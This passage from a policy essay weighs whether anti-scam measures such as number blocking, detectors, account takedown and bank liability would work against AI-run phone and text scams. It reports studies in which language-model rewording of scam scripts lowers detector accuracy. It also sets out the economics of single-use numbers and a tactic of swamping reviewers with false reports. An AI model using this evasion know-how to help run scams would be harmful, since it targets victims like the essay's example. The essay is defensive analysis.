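Scam compounds provide the most direct evidence that gangs move. The Home Office says operators in Southeast Asia relocate compounds or change countries to escape crackdowns, and that similar operations have appeared in South America and Europe, including one with dozens of workers on the Isle of Man. Other gangs may have set up some of these. The Home Office gives no figure for how much fraud the compounds commit before and after a move, so it is unclear how much crackdowns reduce fraud, though moving hundreds of people to another country must at least take time and money.

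On a smaller scale, scammers may have moved between British mobile networks, though nobody seems to have examined this. VodafoneThree's filter stopped nearly all the scam texts sent from its SIMs, but a gang can buy another network's SIMs the same day. The other networks' figures for the same months would show how many of those texts moved.

### Isolating the effect of one measure

No published study appears to isolate the effect of a single measure on a country's fraud losses. Frontier Economics came closest, but its study had no comparison group, and Singapore's figures on its sender register also lack one.

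A regulator could create a comparison group by introducing a measure in stages. For example, it could ask three carriers, chosen by lot, to start a new check on incoming calls in January, and three others to start in July. Banks would record which carrier each scam victim uses. Between January and July, the regulator would compare the change in victims among the first group's customers with the change among the second group's. Anything that affects both groups, such as a new kind of scam or a publicity campaign, would cancel out.

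Displacement can distort this comparison. Suppose that each group has a million customers and 100 victims a month. The check cuts the first group's victims to 70, but gangs shift to the unprotected phones, and the second group's victims rise to 110. The difference between the groups suggests that the check prevents 40 scams a month, but the total has fallen by only 20.

Gangs that dial at random can't easily target one carrier's customers, because they don't know which carrier serves a number. They can much more easily choose which carrier's SIMs to send from, so a test of filters on outgoing texts would need to count scam texts on every network. A study should also count victims of every type of scam, because callers may move to social media.

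Scamwatch received about 2,000 reports of phone scams with losses in 2025. If the test relied on those reports, six months would give about 500 victims in each group, enough to detect a fall of about a fifth but not a tenth. The Australian banks' exchange received almost 200,000 reports of losses in 2025, which would be ample if banks recorded how each scam began. The test should mainly measure the number of victims, because a few huge losses can swing the total amount lost.

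Drawing lots for which customers get protection first would make half of them wait six months, but regulators already impose similar delays. Ofcom's text-blocking rules start about six months later for business texts than for texts between individuals. Where carriers can't all be ready at once, drawing lots for the order would not delay anyone who could have had protection sooner. Ofcom's timetable also lets researchers compare the two kinds of text for about six months, but the comparison is rougher, and gangs may switch to business texts while the rule doesn't cover them.

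Researchers could also compare countries, checking whether losses to phone scams fell after a country introduced border checks on mobile numbers, relative to countries without them. Finland and India introduced theirs in 2023 and 2024, while Britain decided against them. But governments often act after an unusually bad year, and losses would probably have fallen afterward anyway, so the comparison should include several earlier years.

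Comparing countries also requires a common measure. In its 2026 survey, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance asked 58,900 people in 42 countries similar questions. A sample the size of New Zealand's is too small to judge one country, with a margin of error of about 49% either way. Pooling ten countries with samples of that size would cut the margin to about 16%. Comparing ten countries that adopted an anti-scam measure with ten that did not could then detect a large effect, if the alliance keeps its questions the same from now on.

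## Whether the same measures can stop AI-run scams

The measured effects of blocking, takedown and refunds date from years when people still did most of the talking to victims. No published evaluation seems to cover a gang known to leave that work to AI. The case that the same measures would still work has to rest on an argument with five premises:

1. An AI-run scam still needs phone numbers, accounts, websites and payment routes that other companies supply.
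2. Those companies can recognise the scam even when the AI words every conversation differently.
3. They can remove what they supplied before it repays its cost.
4. The gang cannot cheaply move its operation out of reach.
5. Defenders' capacity can grow with the volume of attacks.

If all five are true, it makes little difference whether Helen Marsh's caller is a man or a machine.

### The gang still needs suppliers

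A language model needs a phone line to ring Helen and an account to collect her £9,400, and gangs rent much of this equipment from specialists. In October 2025 police broke up one such supplier, a network that had offered its scam models and technical tools to others. *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025), a press release from Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, reports seven arrests and over 3,000 victims. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* adds that police seized 40,000 SIM cards and about 1,200 devices for running them in bulk, and that the network had links to over 49 million accounts. An AI-run gang that rented from this network would have lost its numbers on the same day as one using human callers.

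A gang can do without some suppliers by running its own language model, as Smith and his colleagues showed with 2024 technology, and by asking victims for cryptocurrency. It can also switch suppliers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes a team that tracks the market in fake accounts and found 17 vendors selling the text-message codes needed to open them.

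But a gang that can choose among suppliers still depends on them. The victim's phone is on a carrier's network, and her savings usually start in a bank. In Singapore, cryptocurrency made up only about 16% of the money lost to scams in the first half of 2026. The premise holds, but it is unclear whether any supplier will notice what the gang is doing.

### Recognising a scam that never repeats itself

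Prasad and colleagues found robocall campaigns by grouping calls that played the same recording, which software can match even when the calls display different numbers. A language model with a synthetic voice produces new sentences and new audio for each victim, so no two calls match and each looks like a separate campaign.

Comparing the meaning of calls is harder than comparing recordings. Altwlkany and colleagues transcribed robocalls, masked the names, phone numbers and sums of money, and used software to group similar texts. The software could not place 11,693 of the 16,177 American transcripts (72%) in any group. Some of these came from small campaigns, which were missed because the software was set to look for groups of about 50 or more. AI calls may be harder to group, because AI callers don't have to repeat a script as robocallers tend to.

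Carriers and apps could instead judge each message separately. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research on scam texts, lists detectors with accuracy of 98.8% to 99.8%, as reported in the studies that introduced them. Tests on AI-written scams give much worse results.

Li, Manickam and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Like a Phisher*, trained ten programs to tell scam calls from ordinary conversations, using 609 Korean transcripts of each kind. They then had GPT-4o reword the scam transcripts, at less than one US cent each. Average accuracy fell from 97.7% to 81.4%. The best program still caught 96% of the reworded scams, while the worst caught 65%.

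This test may understate the problem, because the programs had trained on the original wording of many of the same scripts. It may also overstate the problem, because nobody checked whether the reworded scripts would still deceive a person. The example Li and colleagues print has so much friendly filler that it is hard to tell what the caller wants. Rewording a script to hide the request from software may also hide it from the victim.

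Phishing detectors have a similar weakness. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested five detectors from academic research and five from industry on messages written by people and by AI. On their scale, 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Nine of the ten did worse on the AI-written messages, and the score of the one that did best on human writing fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The tenth improved slightly, from 0.22 to 0.27.

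The scores also depended heavily on which AI had written the messages and how. The detector that was best on human writing scored from 0.19 to 0.64 on messages that six language models produced by the same procedure. Another scored 0.57 on messages reworded by one method and 0.01 on messages reworded by a different one. A detector that does well on messages from current AI models may therefore fail on messages from later ones. Several of the ten detectors are email filters, so the exact scores may not apply to text messages.

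Scams that only try to start a conversation are especially hard to detect. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam messages that people posted on Reddit, tested language models as detectors. The models often caught scams built around a link, such as fake toll notices, but struggled with scams that only invite a reply. They also wrongly flagged many honest messages. Extra training on scam messages did not eliminate these problems.

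Researchers have tried several remedies. *Scam Shield* (2025), for example, trains a detector on 20,000 messages, a third of them AI-disguised scams, and combines several models' votes on each message. This should help against disguises like those in the training set, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest it may not help much against others.

Another approach is to judge the whole conversation. In *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025), the best of four models missed 4.5% of scam conversations in one test set. But its F1 score of 0.90, which combines missed scams and false alarms, implies that about 15% of the conversations it flagged were innocent. That share would be much higher in real use, because scams are far rarer among real conversations than in a test set.

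Few AI-written conversations are available for such tests. The test set in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) includes 18 scam conversations that ChatGPT 5.4 wrote as hard cases. If a detector missed two of the 18, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 35%.

Detectors could also look for the persuasion techniques that scammers use. *PsyScam* (2025) found that AI rewrites of scam messages often change the words but keep the technique, such as claiming that many people have already paid. But genuine messages use these techniques too. When Chen and colleagues compared phishing with genuine messages, only two of 21 pairs of techniques were more common in the AI-written phishing.

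The best reply to these objections is that companies can ignore the words and look at who contacts whom. Altwlkany and colleagues grouped caller numbers that had rung the same honeypot line within 24 hours, without using what the callers said. When they then compared transcripts, American callers in the same group had an average similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.52 for callers in different groups, on a scale where 1 means practically the same message. The method had grouped numbers that belonged together, and it would work just as well if an AI had written every script.

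The researchers had transcripts to check for only 1,459 of the 201,913 American numbers in the analysis. The method depends on callers dialing many numbers with little targeting, so an AI-run gang working from a list of stolen contact details would rarely ring a honeypot.

So companies can recognise a gang that reuses its phone numbers, targets or bank accounts, but they can't rely on recognising what it says, because it can reword everything in its script except the account number for payment.

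### Removing numbers and accounts in time

An AI-run gang may earn back the cost of a number, site or account sooner than a human-run one, because cheap numbers lower that cost and the gang can earn more by using software that holds several conversations at once.

Codes for opening fake accounts are cheap. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025), a news report on the Cambridge study, puts the typical price of a throwaway number at under 30 US cents. The average price of a code across all countries is $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram. The first row of the table repeats the earlier example of a number that costs $20 and earns $10 an hour. The rows at $50 an hour assume that an AI can earn five times as much per account, after the cost of running it.

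| Replacement cost | Earnings per hour | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | 2 hours |
| $20 | $50 | 24 minutes |
| $1 | $10 | 6 minutes |
| $1 | $50 | 72 seconds |
| $100 | $50 | 2 hours |

No company can find and remove an account in 72 seconds. South Korea's police, who are unusually fast, can get a number suspended in about ten minutes, but only after someone reports it. The replacement would have to cost $100 to restore the original two hours.

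Gangs can cut the cost further by using each SIM card more than once. *Identity Amortization* (2026), a study of what fake identities cost, uses older published prices for Google accounts, where a SIM cost up to 42 cents and could serve about five accounts. Each account then cost about 9 cents. Closing one account costs the gang that amount, while closing all five and banning the number costs it about 45 cents. The Cambridge team says that one SIM can serve hundreds of platforms, so a number banned by one platform may still work on all the others. But reusing a number also links the accounts, and platforms could use that link if they pooled their lists of banned numbers.

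A better way to make the premise hold is to limit how much a new account can earn. If, as in the earlier estimates, one conversation in 200 ends in a payment of $150 and each costs the gang 39 cents to run, a conversation earns about 36 cents on average. An account limited to contacting five strangers a day would earn about $1.80 a day, so a $1 account would need 13 hours to break even instead of 72 seconds. Few people write to more than five strangers on their first day with a new number. Small businesses might, and they could apply for a higher limit.

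Slow scams such as romance-baiting leave platforms more time to act, though platforms seldom notice the chats.

This premise is currently false for phone numbers and messaging accounts that scammers use to take small sums quickly. It could become true if countries made phone numbers more expensive and limited what new ones can do. Bank accounts are different because freezing one can also deprive the gang of the money in it, and a mule account that takes in money quickly has more to freeze.

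### Moving out of reach

An AI-run operation is much easier to move than a scam compound. Compound bosses who flee a police crackdown have to find another building and transport hundreds of people. Someone running the same scam on rented computers can copy the software to machines in another country in an afternoon. The operation also has no trafficked workers who could escape and tell the police where it went.

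The gang can also target people in other countries. Human scammers need to speak the victim's language, but a language model can use most widely spoken languages. If scamming people in Britain became difficult, an AI-run gang could use the same software on people in the Netherlands the next day.

But wherever the gang moves its computers, it can show Helen a British number only if it has one or finds a gateway provider that lets a forged one through. The Cambridge data give indirect evidence that local numbers matter. In the month before national elections, the price of fake accounts rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, where contacts can see the account's phone number. The researchers think that political campaigners were buying local numbers to look credible. They found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account from any country will do.

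National rules can also affect the supply of local numbers. According to the University of Cambridge, a code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia in the year to July 2025, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped selling codes for Russian numbers, although some still sold codes for other countries from Russia.

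The premise therefore holds for the phone numbers and bank accounts that a gang needs in the victim's country, but not for its computers and staff. A country can protect its own residents this way, but gangs may then target people in countries where numbers are cheap.

### Keeping up with the volume

Australians made 481,523 scam reports in 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre, or about 1,320 a day. If checking a report takes ten minutes, checking a day's reports takes 220 hours, or about 28 people working eight-hour shifts. Ten times as many reports would need 275 people.

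Those are the people at work on any one day. To cover weekends and leave, the centre would have to employ about 47 people now and 470 in the second case. At an assumed A$120,000 each, 470 people would cost A$56 million a year, which a country can afford and which is less than 3% of what Australians reported losing to scams in 2025.

Speed is a bigger problem than money. A gang can run ten times as many copies of its software within a day, while a government needs months to hire and train reviewers. A gang could also flood the reviewers with false reports. If each false report cost as much as one of Li and colleagues' rewrites, a gang could occupy all 275 reviewers by sending 13,200 reports a day, at a cost of about $90 a day. Reporting centres could defend against this by limiting how many reports one phone number can send.

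Each pattern that Poland's analysts write can stop thousands of texts, because the texts in a campaign resemble one another. If every text were worded differently, each pattern would stop only one, and the analysts' work would grow with the number of texts. Reviewers could then keep up only by acting on something that many attacks share, such as a bank account or a batch of phone numbers.

Time-wasting bots work on human scammers but could be less effective against AI callers. The National Anti-Scam Centre reports that TPG Telecom, an Australian phone company, has been testing chatbots that have taken up seven months of scammers' time. A human scammer can't get that time back, but an AI-run gang can start another call. The gang loses only the price of the conversation, and the phone company pays about as much for its own side. Bots that collect scammers' account details do not have this weakness.

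### Letting software act first

Software can check reports much faster than people, but it will act wrongly on some of them. Suppose that 28% of reported messages are malicious, the share CERT Polska found in 2025, and that the software flags 95% of the malicious ones and 5% of the rest. The table shows the workload if people check only the messages the software flags.

| Reports a day | Reviewers if people check everything | Reviewers if people check flagged reports | Wrong flags a day |
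|---|---|---|---|
| 1,320 | 28 | 8 | 48 |
| 13,200 | 275 | 83 | 475 |

At the higher volume, about one flag in eight is wrong, or 173,000 a year. No government could defend permanently cutting off that many phone numbers by mistake, but most of the harm would be minor if each number were suspended for only a few hours until a person had checked it. Suspensions should therefore expire unless a reviewer confirms them, because otherwise an overworked centre would leave innocent people cut off.

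Tests by Chen and by Li suggest that software would also do less well on AI-written scams than the 95% assumed here. The Home Office plans to work with the City of London Police and the National Crime Agency to try out an AI tool that checks websites for signs of fraud and requests the removal of suspicious ones. Websites are a sensible place to start because a fake bank site has to look like the bank's, whatever the scammer says on the phone.

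The fifth premise holds if software acts first, its actions expire, and people spend their time confirming those actions, but it fails if a person has to approve every action in advance.

### One call from a real number

Suppose Helen gets another call a year later. It comes from a real British mobile number that the gang bought the day before and will never use again. An AI caller poses as the letting agent for her daughter's flat, following a script that a language model wrote just for her using stolen data. The caller asks for £600 in overdue rent, to be paid into a new account.

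If an AI scammer uses a genuine number for only one call, no blocklist will contain the number, because nobody has reported it. Border checks don't apply because the number isn't forged, and a signing system like the American one could give the call its highest rating. That rating wouldn't mean much, since TNS finds that 10% to 12% of American calls that pass verification are unwanted. A single call also gives the carrier no pattern to examine. Altwlkany and colleagues removed numbers that had called only once from their dataset, because these probably belonged to people who had misdialled. The same filter would remove an AI scammer that used each number once.

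Software on Helen's phone could listen for signs of a scam. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) reports that earlier studies found language models doing this have to trade accuracy against speed and miss many scams. A scammer's request for rent also sounds like a genuine one. To her bank, the payment looks like the modest sums many customers send to new payees every day.

This disguise costs the gang money, because it can't spread the price of a phone number over many calls. The table shows how many people the gang could call for each victim who pays, without losing money. It assumes a payment of $800 (roughly £600), 39 cents for each conversation and one number per call. The prices of phone numbers are the Cambridge averages.

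| Country | Price of a number | People the gang can call for each one who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | $0.10 | 1,630 |
| United States | $0.26 | 1,230 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 220 |
| Japan | $4.93 | 150 |

Those prices are for receiving a single code, so a number that can make calls probably costs more. The comparison between countries is more reliable. A gang in Britain can profit from a script that fails 1,600 times for each success, while the same script would lose money in Japan. A script that persuades one person in 50 would be profitable in all four countries. Expensive numbers would therefore stop the less persuasive one-off scams but not the convincing ones.

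The gang also can't easily hide that everything about the scam is new. Helen has never had a call from this number, the number got a new owner yesterday, and she has never paid this account. If the account was also opened last week, the combination is suspicious even though each part is ordinary. The phone company knows about the number and the call, and the two banks know about the payment and the account. No company could see all of this unless they shared the information while Helen was still on the phone. The gang could buy numbers and accounts months ahead to make them look established, but then it would have to pay for them while they sat unused, and a company might discover and remove them all at once.

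In this hard case, the five-premise argument fails before the payment but partly holds afterwards. Helen may realise within a day that the agent never called. If her bank then gets the receiving account frozen, the gang loses whatever money is still in it and needs another account for its next victims.

### Liability, arrests and habits

Some critics would start by making companies bear the losses from scams. Each company would then have to find its own way of preventing them, which is attractive when nobody knows which detector will work against next year's AI. Liability also helps victims when every filter has failed. In the first year of Britain's refund rule, victims got back £173 million, or 88% of the money lost to the scams it covers, according to the Home Office. Helen would get back £500 of her £600 if her bank deducted the full £100 excess.

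The Financial Rights Legal Centre, an Australian consumer group, argues that only far greater industry investment in prevention will reduce losses. When the National Anti-Scam Centre published its 2025 figures, the group complained that the country's new scams law was still "gathering dust". Most of the law's duties won't start until March 2027.

The case for making banks liable for scam losses is strong, and the evidence that the worst British banks improved under liability is better than the evidence for most other measures. But being liable for a scam doesn't make a bank able to detect it. A bank facing many one-off scams might respond by delaying a large share of genuine payments to new payees. Liability also works best when phone companies share what they know with banks.

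One reason to pursue the organisers is that every other measure leaves them free to try again. In October 2025 Britain and the United States imposed sanctions on the Prince Group, a network they accused of involvement in Cambodian scam centres. Britain froze London properties worth more than £125 million. The Home Office says that Cambodia then stepped up its own campaign and that thousands of foreigners have left the compounds.

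An AI-run operation with six people instead of 300 may collapse if police arrest two of them. But those six are much harder to find, because there are no guarded buildings, smuggled workers or survivors to interview. The Home Office says that enforcement against perpetrators will not be enough to prevent widespread harm. Investigators will probably have to trace the money and the rented equipment, as they did with the SIM network, which depends on companies sharing records.

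In the hard case, people's habits are the only defence that works before the payment. Helen could hang up and ring the letting agent on a number she already has. That would work however good the voice was, and she wouldn't have to decide whether she was talking to a machine, which people are bad at. In the experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues, warnings more than halved a scam bot's success.

Even so, a third of the warned volunteers gave in, though they had heard the warning just before the call. A public campaign reaches people months earlier, if at all. Britain is extending its Stop! Think Fraud campaign to more types of fraud, which is worth doing. But honest organisations undermine the advice whenever they ring customers and ask for personal details. Banks could help by telling every customer they call to ring back on the number printed on their card.

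### What a national system should include

The evidence favours the following features. The last column gives the result behind each one.

| Feature | Result behind it |
|---|---|
| Identity checks that make numbers expensive to buy in bulk | A code for a fake account cost $4.93 in Japan and $0.10 in Britain |
| Filters and limits on the network that sends the messages | Scam texts from VodafoneThree's SIMs fell from 1.4 million to 20,000 a day |
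| Immediate suspension that expires unless a person confirms it | South Korea cut the time to suspend a number from days to about ten minutes |
| Removal of everything linked to a confirmed scam | Google used 87 email and four web addresses to find nearly 50,000 accounts |
| Live contact between banks, phone companies and police | Singapore, with bank staff in the police's anti-scam centre, froze money equal to 24% of reported losses in the first half of 2026 |
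| Liability for companies that handle the scam or its money | The five British firms that had received the most scam money for their size cut their rates by 52% to 94% |
| Detector tests on AI-written scams from methods the developers have not seen | One detector's score ranged from 0.19 to 0.64 depending on the AI |
| Records of genuine calls, texts and payments stopped by mistake | Ofcom found that no British provider measures its wrongly blocked texts precisely |
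| A simple public rule to hang up and ring back | Warnings cut a scam bot's success from 77% to 33% |

Some of these results don't come from controlled tests. Warnings have the cleanest evidence, but it comes from a small experiment with nothing at stake. The Japanese price reflects the general cost of SIM cards as well as identity checks. Identity checks also burden people without documents and those with good reasons to be anonymous. A country could reduce this burden by checking only buyers who want more than a few numbers, but a gang could then pay many people to buy one or two each.

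Britain could start with its phone numbers. The Home Office is working on options for a central database that would show phone companies the current status and owner of each number. The database would be more useful against AI-run scams if it also recorded when each number last changed hands. A phone company could then tell a bank that its customer was talking to someone whose number had changed hands the day before, without revealing who owned the number or what anyone had said. The bank could hold the £600 for an hour and ask Helen to ring the letting agent.
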